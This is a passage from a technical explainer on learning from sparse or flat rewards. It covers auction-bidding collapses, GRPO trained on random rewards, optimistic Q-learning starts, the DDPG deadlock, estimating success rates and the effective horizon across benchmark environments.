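A learner can also reach a flat region after it has started to improve. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid for advertising space in five successive auctions against a rival that always bids 5. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In the case they examine in detail, each win is worth 10, paid at the end of the episode. The best policy is to bid just over 5 every time, for a total profit of nearly 25. An agent that always bids below 5 wins nothing and scores 0, whether it bids 1 or 4.99.

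The starting policy largely determined whether learning began. When Kumar and colleagues initialised the network in a standard way, without regard to the size of its bids, 17 of 18 REINFORCE runs scored zero in all 500 training rounds. The other run collapsed early. Half of the 18 runs used a learned baseline, which made little difference.

The researchers then set the initial bids to average 10, the price at which a win breaks even. These agents won auctions from the start and could learn that winning with lower bids earned more. But none of the 18 REINFORCE runs with a fixed step size kept a high reward. Ten improved briefly before their reward collapsed to nearly zero, two stayed at a low reward, and six never reached a useful reward.

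The collapses happen because the most profitable bids are right next to the flat region. As the agent improves, its bids fall towards 5, and a step that is slightly too large puts most of them below it. If the average bid drops to 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the minimum in these experiments, a winning bid must be at least five standard deviations above the average. At 250 bids per round, the agent would see one about every 14,000 rounds. REINFORCE without a baseline makes no update in the rounds between, so a single bad step can permanently undo the learning.

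Agents with a learned value estimate, or critic, could improve for much longer but then also collapse. Kumar and colleagues examined one of them shortly before its collapse, in a state with two auctions left. Bidding just under 5 was worth about 10 and bidding just over 5 about 15, but the critic's estimates implied about 0 and -5. The critic had apparently failed to learn that the payment for a win arrives later, so it treated a win as a pure cost, and the updates favoured losing bids. This is one state in one run, so it shows how such a collapse can happen but not how often critics cause it.

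Limiting the size of each update helped the most consistently. With this change, all 18 REINFORCE runs that started from the higher bids kept a high reward, defined as an average of at least 5 over the last 100 rounds. Some agents with a critic still collapsed, which is expected if their updates pointed in the wrong direction. Each setting had only three runs with different random seeds, but the difference between none of 18 and all 18 is hard to attribute to chance.

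### Training on random rewards

If rewards are random, with a coin toss giving each attempt 1 or 0, every policy has the same expected return, so the true gradient is zero, as Oertell, Zhan and colleagues point out. But the attempts in a group usually receive different rewards, so their advantages aren't zero. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* contrasts random rewards with a reward that the learner never receives, where the policy gradient is always zero.

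In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics. Its accuracy on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, although one would expect training on random rewards to achieve nothing on average. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points. Random rewards often failed to improve other families of models.

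Oertell and colleagues tested four learning algorithms with random rewards. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, stay close to the true gradient. RLOO is a form of REINFORCE whose baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the others, and REBEL approximates the natural policy gradient. Both left the accuracy of a Qwen mathematics model unchanged. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, and GRPO raised it under one random seed and lowered it under another. The researchers also tested GRPO and REINFORCE, without a language model, on a choice between two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE showed no such tendency.

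Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts such as clipping. PPO and GRPO take several steps on the same batch, and clipping keeps the policy from moving too far by removing the reward for raising an action's probability once it has grown by, typically, 20 per cent. It limits decreases in the same way. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives the example of a word with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops the increase. A word at 0.5 has to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. Random pushes up and down would otherwise cancel, but clipping restrains only the downward pushes on very likely words, so the policy drifts towards what it already tends to do. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers in which the model wrote out its reasoning as computer code rose from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent, and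 they think this habit improved its accuracy.

Researchers still disagree about how much clipping explains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes two rival explanations. One is that the model had seen the test before. It could complete over half of the problems from memory when given the first 60 per cent of each, while a Llama model could complete 4 per cent, and its gains largely vanished on a newer test. The other is that random rewards harm strong models less because few of their answers are wrong, so the rewards rarely reinforce a mistake. Supporters of this second view calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter.

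Newer experiments suggest that neither of these is a complete explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two versions of the same language model, one from slightly later in its training, and trained both on the same sets of answers with the same random rewards, so any difference in results must come from the models. The later version gained 4.5 percentage points on average with one set of answers and 13.7 with the other, while the earlier version gained 0.6 and 2.9. The problems were newly generated, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. The most striking result, a rise from 13.5 to 80 per cent, is weaker evidence because it is the best of 16 runs, and large random updates will produce some lucky runs.

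None of this is likely to help an untrained agent much on MountainCar. GRPO's advantages are all zero there, so clipping has no effect. Random rewards would change the policy, but probably only by reinforcing behaviours it already has, and an untrained agent has no useful ones. Mao and colleagues saw something similar in language models, where early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards.

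## Value learners, starting estimates and the per-step penalty

A policy-gradient learner learns nothing useful from a batch of MountainCar episodes that all return -200. A value learner can sometimes make progress with the same reward, because it also compares the actions it has tried with the ones it hasn't. Whether that comparison helps depends on its starting estimates.

The standard method of this kind is Q-learning, which dates from 1989. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′. It then makes the update

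Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,·) - Q(s,a)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate moves, and "max" stands for the highest estimate among the actions available in s′. At the goal there is no future reward, so the max counts as 0. If each action always has the same result, α can be 1, and the update becomes

Q(s,a) ← r + γ max Q(s′,·)

### A four-cell corridor by hand

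In this example, an agent starts in cell 2 of a row of four cells, and the goal is cell 4. The agent can go left (L) or right (R) in cells 2 and 3, but only right in cell 1, which is a dead end. All estimates start at 0. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties by going left, to make the task as hard as possible.

Suppose first that the reward is 0 per step and +1 at the goal. The agent goes left to cell 1, and its new estimate for that step is 0 + γ × 0 = 0. When it returns to cell 2, both estimates there are still 0, so it goes left again and moves between the two cells forever. If it breaks ties with a coin toss instead, it wanders at random and takes 8 steps on average to reach the goal. Only the last step changes an estimate, raising Q(3,R) from 0 to 1.

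Now suppose that every step earns -1, including the one that reaches the goal. With γ = 1, the first episode goes as follows:

| Step | Move | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 → 1 | Q(2,L) = -1 + 0 = -1 |
| 2 | 1 → 2 | Q(1,R) = -1 + 0 = -1 |
| 3 | 2 → 3 | Q(2,R) = -1 + 0 = -1 |
| 4 | 3 → 2 | Q(3,L) = -1 - 1 = -2 |
| 5 | 2 → 1 | Q(2,L) = -1 - 1 = -2 |
| 6 | 1 → 2 | Q(1,R) = -1 - 1 = -2 |
| 7 | 2 → 3 | Q(2,R) = -1 + 0 = -1 |
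| 8 | 3 → 4 | Q(3,R) = -1 + 0 = -1 |

After step 1, the agent's estimate for going left from cell 2 is lower than its estimate for going right, which it hasn't tried. So at step 3 it goes right. It retreats once more at steps 4 and 5, but each retreat lowers the estimate for retreating. The reward is the same at every step, so it doesn't favour either direction. The agent advances because the starting estimate of 0 for an untried action is higher than its estimate for any action it has tried.

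### Why the search stays short

Eight steps is no faster than the coin-tossing agent's average, but the difference can be enormous in a harder corridor. Suppose there are twenty cells before the goal, and every cell except the first offers two actions, one leading to the next cell and the other back to the first. A random agent has to choose correctly 19 times in a row to reach the goal, which takes about 1.6 million steps on average. A Q-learner with the step penalty and zero starting estimates needs at most 609 steps, however it breaks ties.

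This is because the sum of all the agent's estimates, minus the highest estimate in its current cell, falls by exactly 1 per step. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, M(s), and replaces that estimate with -1 + M(s′), so the sum changes by -1 + M(s′) - M(s). The subtracted term changes from M(s) to M(s′), which cancels everything except the -1. The difference starts at 0, and M is 0 at the goal, so the number of steps taken equals the sum of the final estimates with the sign reversed. In the table above, the five final estimates do add up to -8.

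An estimate also never falls below the true value of its action, which is minus the number of steps on the shortest route to the goal that begins with that action. The sum of these route lengths is therefore an upper limit on the search. In the twenty-cell corridor, the 19 wrong actions each have a shortest route of 21 steps, which adds 399, and the onward actions add 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210. The argument assumes that every action moves the agent to a different cell. Actions that leave it in place can at most double the limit.

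### The penalty as an optimistic start

With a discount factor below 1, the step penalty is equivalent to a sparse reward combined with high starting estimates. To show this, add the constant c = 1/(1 - γ) to every estimate and write Q′ = Q + c. For a step that doesn't reach the goal, the penalty version sets Q(s,a) to -1 + γ max Q(s′,·). In terms of Q′, this is

Q′(s,a) ← c - 1 + γ(max Q′(s′,·) - c) = γ max Q′(s′,·)

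because c - γc = 1. The step reward has disappeared. For the step that reaches the goal, the penalty version sets Q(s,a) to -1, so Q′(s,a) becomes c - 1 = γ/(1 - γ). Estimates that started at 0 now start at 1/(1 - γ).

A Q-learner with -1 per step and zero starting estimates therefore behaves exactly like one with 0 per step, a goal reward of γ/(1 - γ) and starting estimates of 1/(1 - γ). With γ = 0.99, the goal reward is 99 and every estimate starts at 100. The two learners' estimates always differ by a constant, so both learners rank the actions the same way. This also holds for learning rates below 1 and for actions with uncertain results. Dividing the rewards and estimates by 99 gives the usual goal reward of 1, with starting estimates of about 1.01.

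These starting values are optimistic, since no action can return more than the goal reward. The per-step penalty gives the agent no more information about the goal than the sparse reward does, but it helps because it makes seemingly neutral estimates of zero too high.

Treating truncation as a true ending breaks this equivalence. The last step before the time limit then has the same target as the step that reaches the goal, which is -1 in the penalty version and 99 in the shifted version. In effect, the program gives the agent the full goal reward for running out of time.

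### From exponential to polynomial search

Whitehead (1991) showed that a Q-learner with a goal-only reward and zero starting estimates walks at random until its first success. The analysis covers idealised worlds in which every action can be undone and the mix of helpful and unhelpful actions is the same everywhere except at the outer edge. Let p be the share of actions that lead away from the goal, among those that change the distance to it. If p is above one half, the expected search time grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal, by a factor that approaches p/(1 - p) for each extra step. With p = 0.55, adding 50 steps to that distance multiplies the expected search time by about 23,000.

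When p is one half, the time grows only linearly with that distance, provided the start's distance from the goal stays fixed. This is why the coin-tossing agent did reasonably well in the four-cell corridor. Whitehead expected p to be above one half in many interesting problems. For example, someone fitting engine parts together at random is more likely to do something useless or harmful than helpful. Whitehead proposed help from others, such as a critic that immediately rewards good actions and penalises bad ones.

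*Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) showed that the agent doesn't need such help if the designer changes the reward or the starting estimates. With a reward of -1 per step and starting estimates of zero, the number of steps to the first success grows at most with the cube of the number of states, n. The counting argument above gives the same result, because n states have at most about n² actions between them, and no shortest route is much longer than n steps. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) gives tight bounds for Q-learning and for Q-hat-learning, a variant that assumes each action will have its worst possible result.

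*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997), a doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account. It proves that discounting doesn't change the cubic bound for the step penalty, and that a goal reward of 1 with estimates starting at 1 has the same bound. Koenig also points out that replaying stored experience doesn't help with a goal-only reward and zero initial estimates. Before the first success, every stored step just updates an estimate from 0 to 0.

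No method that must learn the effects of its actions by trying them can guarantee a better bound than cubic. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons construct a world in which unlucky tie-breaking can force any such method to take at least (n³ - n)/6 steps. Remembering a map of the explored area still helps in some worlds. According to the formulas for another of their examples, Q-learning can need 62,475 steps in a world of 101 states, while a version that plans its route on a learned map needs at most 3,974.

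These bounds cover only the time to the first success, in worlds where an action always has the same result. When results are random, the agent has to average over several attempts, and a run of bad results can push its estimate for a good action below the true value. An agent that always takes the highest-rated action may then never try the good action again. Koenig left the analysis of Q-learning in such worlds to future work.

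### Choosing the reward and the start together

The starting estimate that separates exploration from repetition depends on the reward. Suppose that every ordinary step earns r and all estimates start at Q₀. If the agent takes an action for the first time and lands in a state it hasn't visited, the update is

Q(s,a) ← Q₀ + α(1 - γ)(r/(1 - γ) - Q₀)

The estimate therefore moves towards r/(1 - γ), the return from receiving r forever. In *Reward function and initial values* (2006), Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat use this threshold to distinguish three kinds of early behaviour. If Q₀ is above it, tried actions lose value and the agent explores systematically. If Q₀ equals it, the estimates don't change and the agent acts at random. If Q₀ is below it, tried actions gain value and the agent keeps repeating them, which the researchers call "moving round in circles".

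The threshold is r/(1 - γ), where r is the reward per step. With a goal-only reward, the threshold is 0, so the common choice of zero starting estimates gives random behaviour. With -1 per step and γ = 0.99, it is -100, which makes zero estimates highly optimistic. With +1 per step and the same γ, it is 100, and an agent starting from zero prefers actions it has already tried. The goal reward must also exceed the threshold, or the best policy is to stay away from the goal.

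Matignon and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 maze in which a simulated mouse often didn't move in the intended direction. Starting the estimates above the threshold helped the mouse find the goal sooner in the first trials, although the worst-case bounds don't cover such uncertain moves. Later it took more steps per trial than a mouse whose estimates started at the threshold, because it was still exploring. The higher the starting estimates, the longer this lasted. The researchers didn't report results for estimates that started below the threshold, because the mouse took too long to reach the goal.

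Another experiment used a pendulum that, like the car in MountainCar, has to swing back and forth to build momentum, in this case to stand upright. The agent earned a reward of 1 while the pendulum was nearly upright and 0 otherwise. Training was very hard when the value estimates started at 0, and starting them at 0.1 made learning noticeably faster. A small increase is enough because the agent only needs its estimates for tried and untried actions to differ.

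### MountainCar without random actions

The textbook's MountainCar experiment relies on the same effect. Sutton and Barto's agent starts with all its estimates at zero and always takes the action with the highest estimate, never deliberately acting at random. The car loses a point at every step, so the true values are all negative and the starting estimates are optimistic.

At first the car moves slowly near the valley floor, so the estimates for those combinations of position and velocity fall. The states whose estimates are still high have higher speeds or lie further up the slopes, and the car has to make larger swings to reach them. Seeking out these unfamiliar states gives the agent a reason to keep pushing the same way, which tends to increase the car's energy.

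The agent estimates values with *tile coding*, which covers the range of positions and velocities with several overlapping grids and adds up one adjustable number from each. Similar states share some of these numbers, so lowering the estimate in one state also lowers it in nearby states. After a few visits, the agent can treat a small neighbourhood as explored, while distant states keep their optimistic values.

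A 200-step limit would have sent this agent back to the valley floor twice during its long first episode. But the agent would have kept its estimates, so its third attempt would have differed from its first. An optimistic value learner can therefore learn which states to avoid even while all its returns are the same. This signal is temporary, though, and if the estimates all settle near -100 before the agent finds the goal, they no longer help it choose between actions.

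### When random resets help

In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) tested MountainCar with both kinds of reward. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. At every training step, the program moved the car back to its starting point with a small fixed probability. These resets didn't erase what the network had learned, and the program didn't treat them as endings when calculating update targets.

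The researchers used two rewards, one that gave +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and one that gave -1 per step and 0 for the step that reached the goal. They also used two valleys, the standard one with its left wall at x = -1.2 and a wider one with the wall at -1.7, where the car could get trapped far from the goal. For each combination of reward, valley and reset rate, they trained 2,048 networks for 150,000 steps.

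Resets helped with the goal-only reward in the wider valley, but not with either reward in the standard valley. Where they helped, moderate reset rates brought the car to the goal more often during training, and more networks learned to reach it within 200 steps. Very frequent resets did harm because they interrupted the swings the car needed to build up speed. With the step penalty, the reset rate made little difference to learning in the wider valley, except that the highest rates made it slightly worse.

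The goal-only reward caused no trouble in the standard valley, even though a random agent almost never gets out within 200 steps. Zhou and colleagues describe no such limit on their training episodes. Their agent took mostly random actions in the first part of training, so it had thousands of steps to reach the goal by luck.

According to the researchers, the step penalty gives the network a signal at every step, whether or not the car reaches the goal, so exploration is no longer the main obstacle. The equivalence above suggests why a constant penalty can do this. An untrained network's outputs are typically close to zero, but under the penalty, with the γ of 0.98 used here, endless failure is worth -50. The network's starting estimates are therefore much more optimistic under the penalty than under the goal-only reward, where they are barely optimistic at all.

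The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. The researchers tuned the training separately for each reward, and the learning rate was forty times higher with the step penalty. Separate tuning is sensible for measuring the effect of resets, but it makes the two rewards harder to compare. A more direct test would keep the goal-only reward and raise the network's starting outputs.

### Why optimism fades in neural networks

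Raising the outputs at the start may not be enough. In a table, lowering the estimate for one action leaves the others unchanged. In a neural network, many estimates share the same weights, so an update that lowers the estimate for a visited state usually lowers the estimates for unvisited states too. In the extreme case, all the outputs fall together, and the network gives low estimates even to states the agent has never seen.

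Lobel, Gottesman and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Initialization for Exploration in Continuous Control*, prevent this by keeping the optimism outside the network. Their method, called DOIE, stores the combinations of state and action that the agent has already tried. For any new combination, it finds the distance d to the nearest stored one and calculates how well known it is:

κ = 1/(1 + (d/d₀)²)

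The constant d₀ sets how quickly familiarity fades with distance. A combination the agent has already tried has κ = 1, one at distance d₀ has κ = 0.5, and one three times as far away has κ = 0.1. The agent then mixes the network's estimate, Q, with an upper limit on the possible return, Qmax:

Q⁺ = κQ + (1 - κ)Qmax

The method uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to value the next state in its updates. Unfamiliar actions keep a value close to Qmax until the agent tries something similar, no matter how far the network's own estimates fall. Once the agent has tried everything, Q⁺ equals Q and the method becomes ordinary Q-learning.

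The designer can also make Qmax depend on the state. For MountainCar, the researchers calculated how many steps the car would need to reach the goal if it travelled straight there at top speed. From near the valley floor this is about 14 steps, which the real car can't achieve, so the limit is still optimistic. But it makes states near the goal more attractive to explore first.

This version learned fastest in a test with episodes of only 80 steps. The method also worked, though more slowly, when the researchers deliberately misled it by setting Qmax higher for states further from the goal. The car still solved the task in all ten runs, because exploring the misleading states removed their extra value. An ordinary network learner failed to solve the task in the allotted time, as did one whose optimism came only from a higher starting bias in the network. Adding a reward for progress towards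 the goal (examined in a later section) led to a solution in only three of ten runs. The car kept pushing to the right, which earned it small rewards but never got it up the hill.

Optimism of this kind depends on a sensible measure of distance. Positions and velocities are easy to compare after rescaling, and Lobel and colleagues also got good results on a simulated hopping robot with 19 state and action dimensions. The right measure is less obvious for camera images, where a small change in the pixels can matter a great deal or not at all. The method also has to search its stored examples for the nearest one. To save time, the researchers kept only examples that were far enough apart, but the more they discarded, the less thoroughly the agent explored.

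### Finding the reward without learning from it

A learner can also fail after it has found the reward, even if it keeps finding it. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The Problem with DDPG*, studied this failure in DDPG, the method that did poorly on continuous MountainCar. DDPG's critic estimates Q(s,a), and its policy network, the actor, chooses an action, which can be any number within a range. Because DDPG can't compare every possible action, it checks whether an action slightly larger or smaller than the actor's current choice would raise the critic's estimate, and moves the actor in that direction.

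The researchers built a very easy task. The agent starts at position 0 on a line and can move up to 0.1 left or right at each step. Any move to the left of 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Otherwise the reward is 0, and the episode ends after 50 steps.

With DDPG's usual exploration noise, only 94 per cent of runs succeeded. To rule out poor exploration as the cause, the researchers replaced one action in ten with a random one, which gave the agent at least a 5 per cent chance of success on the first step of every episode. About 1 per cent of the 10,000 runs still failed after 100,000 training steps. In the failed runs, the actor always moved as far right as it could. The agent kept reaching the reward through random actions, and after each failed episode the networks trained on an average of about six rewarded examples.

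The trouble began before the agent first found the reward. An untrained critic's estimates always differ by chance from one action to another, and the actor follows those differences. When the researchers removed the reward altogether, the actor quickly drifted to one extreme or the other. Runs were therefore more likely to succeed if the agent found the reward early. In 63 per cent of the runs, it did so within 50 steps, and all of those runs succeeded. Among runs that took longer than 1,600 steps, only 87 per cent succeeded.

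Suppose the actor has drifted to the right and the critic has learned the values of that policy correctly. An action that takes the agent past 0 is worth 1, because the reward follows at once. Every other action is worth 0, because the actor will move right from then on and never collect anything. The critic's estimate is therefore a step function of the action, flat on both sides of the jump. The actor's choice is on the lower side, where a slightly different action is worth no more, so the actor doesn't change. The critic doesn't change either, because its estimates are already correct for that actor. Matheron and colleagues proved that this combination is a fixed point, meaning no training example can change either network.

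An experiment confirmed this by letting the best possible policy choose the actions after 20,000 steps. The agent then collected ideal examples, but the runs that were already stuck did not recover. Ordinary Q-learning would have used these examples, because it values the next state by its best action. DDPG values it by the action its actor would choose, and in the stuck runs the actor always chooses badly.

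The proof assumes a critic that can represent a perfectly sharp step. A real network usually smooths the step into a slope, and if the slope reaches the actor's current choice, it leads the actor back towards the reward. This explains why only 1 per cent of the runs failed even though about half of the actors drifted the wrong way. In one failed run, the critic had instead formed a dip between the actor's choice and the rewarded actions, which kept the actor where it was.

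A step penalty wouldn't remove this deadlock. With -1 per step, actions that succeed immediately are worth -1 and all others are worth -1/(1 - γ), so the critic's value function is still flat on both sides of a jump. The penalty might change how the actor drifts early in training, but an actor that reached the same position would be just as stuck.

Changing how the actor learns did work. The researchers had the program sample 100 actions and trained the actor to choose the one the critic rated highest. The success rate quickly reached 100 per cent. Soft Actor-Critic, a related method whose actor chooses actions with some randomness, also solved the task every time. On two simulated robots with sparse rewards, the sampling version did better than ordinary DDPG, which suggests that the deadlock also occurs in larger problems. But the researchers caution that other known weaknesses of DDPG may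 contribute to the difference, and they didn't measure how much of it came from the deadlock.

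## Measuring whether random behaviour finds useful reward

You can check whether a reward is flat with less compute than training takes by running the untrained agent for a batch of episodes with learning switched off and counting how many reach the goal. If 12 out of 4,000 episodes reach it, the estimated success rate p is 0.3 per cent, and the agent will succeed on average about once every 330 episodes (1/p).

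The test has to use the same network, exploration noise and time limit as the planned training run. In MountainCar, removing the bias units or holding each action for ten steps can completely change the success rate. Recording p separately for each task or starting position also helps. An agent that succeeds half the time on half of its tasks and never on the rest averages 25 per cent, which looks adequate even though half the tasks give it nothing to learn from.

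### When every test episode fails

A count of zero is harder to interpret. If the true success rate is p, then N independent episodes all fail with probability (1 - p)^N. This probability is 5 per cent when

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

so N failures in a row rule out any rate above about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. In the same way, a hundred failed episodes don't show that success is impossible, because the agent might still succeed once in 34.

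In the twenty-cell corridor, where a coin-tossing agent succeeds about once in 690 episodes, a test of a hundred episodes would produce no successes 86 per cent of the time. With the reward ten cells further away, it would almost always produce none, so a test this short can't show whether the task is learnable.

Showing that success is too rare can take more episodes than the training itself. If a team can run 10,000 training episodes and wants to show that the agent would average less than one success, it needs to rule out any p above 1/10,000. Doing so with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 failures in a row. In practice, it would take fewer episodes to start training and watch for the first success. Confirming that success is common is much easier. At p = 1 per cent, 300 episodes have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one success.

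The formula also assumes that the episodes are independent. A network with fixed weights tends to behave similarly in every episode, so twenty failures by one network may provide little more evidence than one failure. In random weight guessing, the test Oller and colleagues ran on MountainCar, N is therefore closer to the number of networks than to the number of episodes.

An agent can learn from partial successes too, so the test should record returns as well as arrivals. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* proposes the initial return entropy, which measures how unpredictable the return of a uniformly random policy is. It is zero if every episode returns the same number, one bit if a pass-or-fail task succeeds half the time, and about 0.016 bits in the twenty-cell corridor without discounting. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change it, so a task where all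 failures score -200 has no higher entropy than one where they all score 0. But entropy doesn't distinguish helpful differences in return from misleading ones. In continuous MountainCar, random episodes have many different returns, and the agent learns from those differences to stand still.

### When only one sequence of actions pays

Suppose an environment offers A actions at each step and lasts T steps (its *horizon*). There are A^T possible sequences of actions. If exactly one of them earns a reward, a uniformly random agent finds it with probability 1/A^T per episode.

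A cleverer search may do little better than random behaviour. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) study deterministic environments, where an action always has the same result in the same state. They prove that in the worst case, with A actions and episodes of T steps, any algorithm needs about T × A^T/2 steps for an even chance of finding the best policy. A failed action sequence doesn't show which of the others might work, so the algorithm has to try about half of them.

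The optimistic Q-learner in the previous section avoided this problem because its corridor had only twenty cells before the goal. All half a million possible sequences of 19 choices passed through those cells, so the agent could reuse what it learned about each cell. In the worst case, every sequence passes through states that no other sequence visits.

Most benchmarks are far easier than the worst case. In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. For a version with three actions and 50-step episodes, the worst-case formula gives about 10^25 training steps, but Laidlaw and colleagues report that PPO found the best policy in about 330,000 steps and DQN in about 40,000. Many action sequences get the chicken across, and even a random agent averages 0.14 points per episode, compared with 6 for the best policy.

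### Random values and a few steps of lookahead

To explain such results, Laidlaw and colleagues look at the random policy's Q-function, which gives the average return from taking action a in state s and then acting at random until the episode ends. In a pass-or-fail task without discounting, this average is the probability of success.

At the start of the twenty-cell corridor, a coin-tossing agent reaches the prize about once in 450 episodes if it first steps right, and about once in 1,470 if it first steps left. Both probabilities are tiny, but stepping right has the higher value, and an agent that always took the higher-valued action would walk straight to the prize. However, it would need several thousand random episodes per action to measure the difference reliably.

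In some environments, the random policy's values rank the actions wrongly. A dangerous path to a large reward, for example, may get a low value because an agent acting at random usually falls off it. The agent can correct this by looking ahead: it tries every possible sequence of k actions, acts randomly after each, and takes the first action of the best sequence. With k = 1, it only compares the random policy's values for single actions. A larger k lets it find short stretches of precise behaviour that random actions would spoil.

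Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), which chooses the actions of an episode one at a time. For each choice, it does the following:

1. It replays the actions it has already chosen.
2. It tries each of the A^k sequences of the next k actions, following each with random behaviour to the end of the episode. It repeats this m times per sequence.
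3. It averages the returns for each sequence and keeps the first action of the best one.

There are T choices to make, each requires A^k × m episodes, and an episode has T steps. The total is T²A^k m steps, which can also be written as T²A^H, where

H = k + log_A m

H is the *effective horizon*. It uses the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy, and the k that minimises H. For example, with four actions, two steps of lookahead and 64 random continuations, H is 2 + 3 = 5, so each choice takes 4⁵ = 1,024 episodes. The number of episodes grows exponentially with H rather than with T, and H can be much smaller than T.

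In Freeway, ten steps into the game, the random policy's value is 0.136 for moving up, 0.118 for staying put and 0.116 for moving down. Moving up is indeed the best action. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that H is at most 8.1 for the 50-step version, which lowers the estimate from 10^25 steps to about 18 million. GORP needed about 5 million steps.

### Sparse, dense and delayed rewards

Three toy environments from the same paper show what the effective horizon depends on. Each has one correct action per step. The numbers below are for 20 steps with two available actions at each step, without discounting.

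| Reward | Average random return after a correct first action | After a wrong first action | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 1 for a fully correct sequence | 1/524,288 | 0 | About 20 |
| Dense: 1 for each correct action before the first mistake | Almost 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Delayed: the dense rewards, paid at the end | Almost 2 | 0 | 1 |

With the sparse reward, an agent acting at random still has to choose correctly between two actions 19 times in a row after a correct first action. The random policy's values favour the correct action, so k = 1 is enough, but m has to be around half a million to detect the difference. This makes the effective horizon about as long as the real one, and GORP needs about 420 million steps.

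The dense reward gives at least 1 for a correct first action and nothing for a wrong one, so one random continuation of each is enough to tell them apart. GORP therefore needs only 800 steps, and H stays at 1 however long the episode is.

Delaying those rewards to the end of the episode changes nothing for GORP, because the total for every sequence stays the same. An agent that makes its first mistake at the sixth step still finishes with 5 points. The random values and the number of continuations needed to measure them therefore stay the same too. By this measure, a late reward does no harm as long as better and worse behaviour still get different totals. The sparse reward also arrives at the end, but it gives zero both to an agent that makes 19 correct choices and to one that makes none.

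This result applies to a learner that compares whole episodes from the same starting point. Delay can still hurt a learner that uses value estimates, because the reward then has to spread back through more steps. Delay hurt such a learner in the laser game of Molinghen and Lenaerts.

### Results on 155 benchmark environments

To test the effective horizon, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 small gridworlds from MiniGrid. For each one, a program recorded every transition and reward from every reachable state, sometimes covering tens of millions of states. The researchers could then calculate the random policy's values exactly and check whether acting greedily on them (k = 1) was optimal. They also trained PPO for up to 5 million steps in each environment.

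| Is acting greedily on the random policy's values optimal? | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77 per cent of the environments where the greedy policy was optimal and in 29 per cent of the others. So in many popular benchmarks, random behaviour provides enough information to identify the best action.

The 24 failures in the first row show that k = 1 doesn't make a task easy. Some tasks have k = 1 automatically. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that acting greedily on the random policy's values is always optimal in a deterministic task with a pass-or-fail reward at the end, if no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. Under the random policy, an action has a value above zero if success is still possible after it and exactly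 zero otherwise, so the greedy agent never rules out success. But if the positive value is one in a trillion, the agent will in practice measure zero for both kinds of action.

Greedy behaviour is optimal in all 33 BRIDGE gridworlds, yet PPO failed in seven of them. Greedy behaviour is also optimal in a 15-step version of Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game known for its rare rewards. The random agent's average return in that version rounds to zero, and PPO, DQN and GORP all failed to find the reward, even though GORP had 100 million steps.

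The effective horizon accounts for this difference because it includes m. Among the environments that PPO solved, the number of steps predicted from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed, where 1 would mean that both put the environments in the same order. For DQN the correlation was 0.74. The worst-case formula's correlations were only 0.24 for PPO and 0.15 for DQN. PPO's and DQN's training times had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, so the effective horizon predicted each algorithm's training time about as well as the other algorithm's training time did.

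The predictions were less accurate in absolute terms, and half of those for PPO were off by a factor of more than 31. A cut-off on the predicted number of steps, chosen with hindsight, correctly classified 86 per cent of the environments as solved or unsolved by PPO. Guessing "solved" every time would have been right for 61 per cent. For DQN, the cut-off was also right for 86 per cent, but the same guess would have been right for 75 per cent.

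### Weaker predictions for shaped rewards

A designer would most like to know whether changing the reward will help. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid tasks with added rewards for getting closer to the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. They compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

These predictions are much weaker than the main result, though the researchers call them accurate. For DQN, a simpler measure called the effective planning window did twice as well, with a correlation of 0.70. It counts how many steps ahead the agent must look if it ignores all later rewards. The comparison also leaves out every task where the learner failed with either version of the reward, so it doesn't cover the most important case, in which an added reward makes an otherwise unlearnable task learnable.

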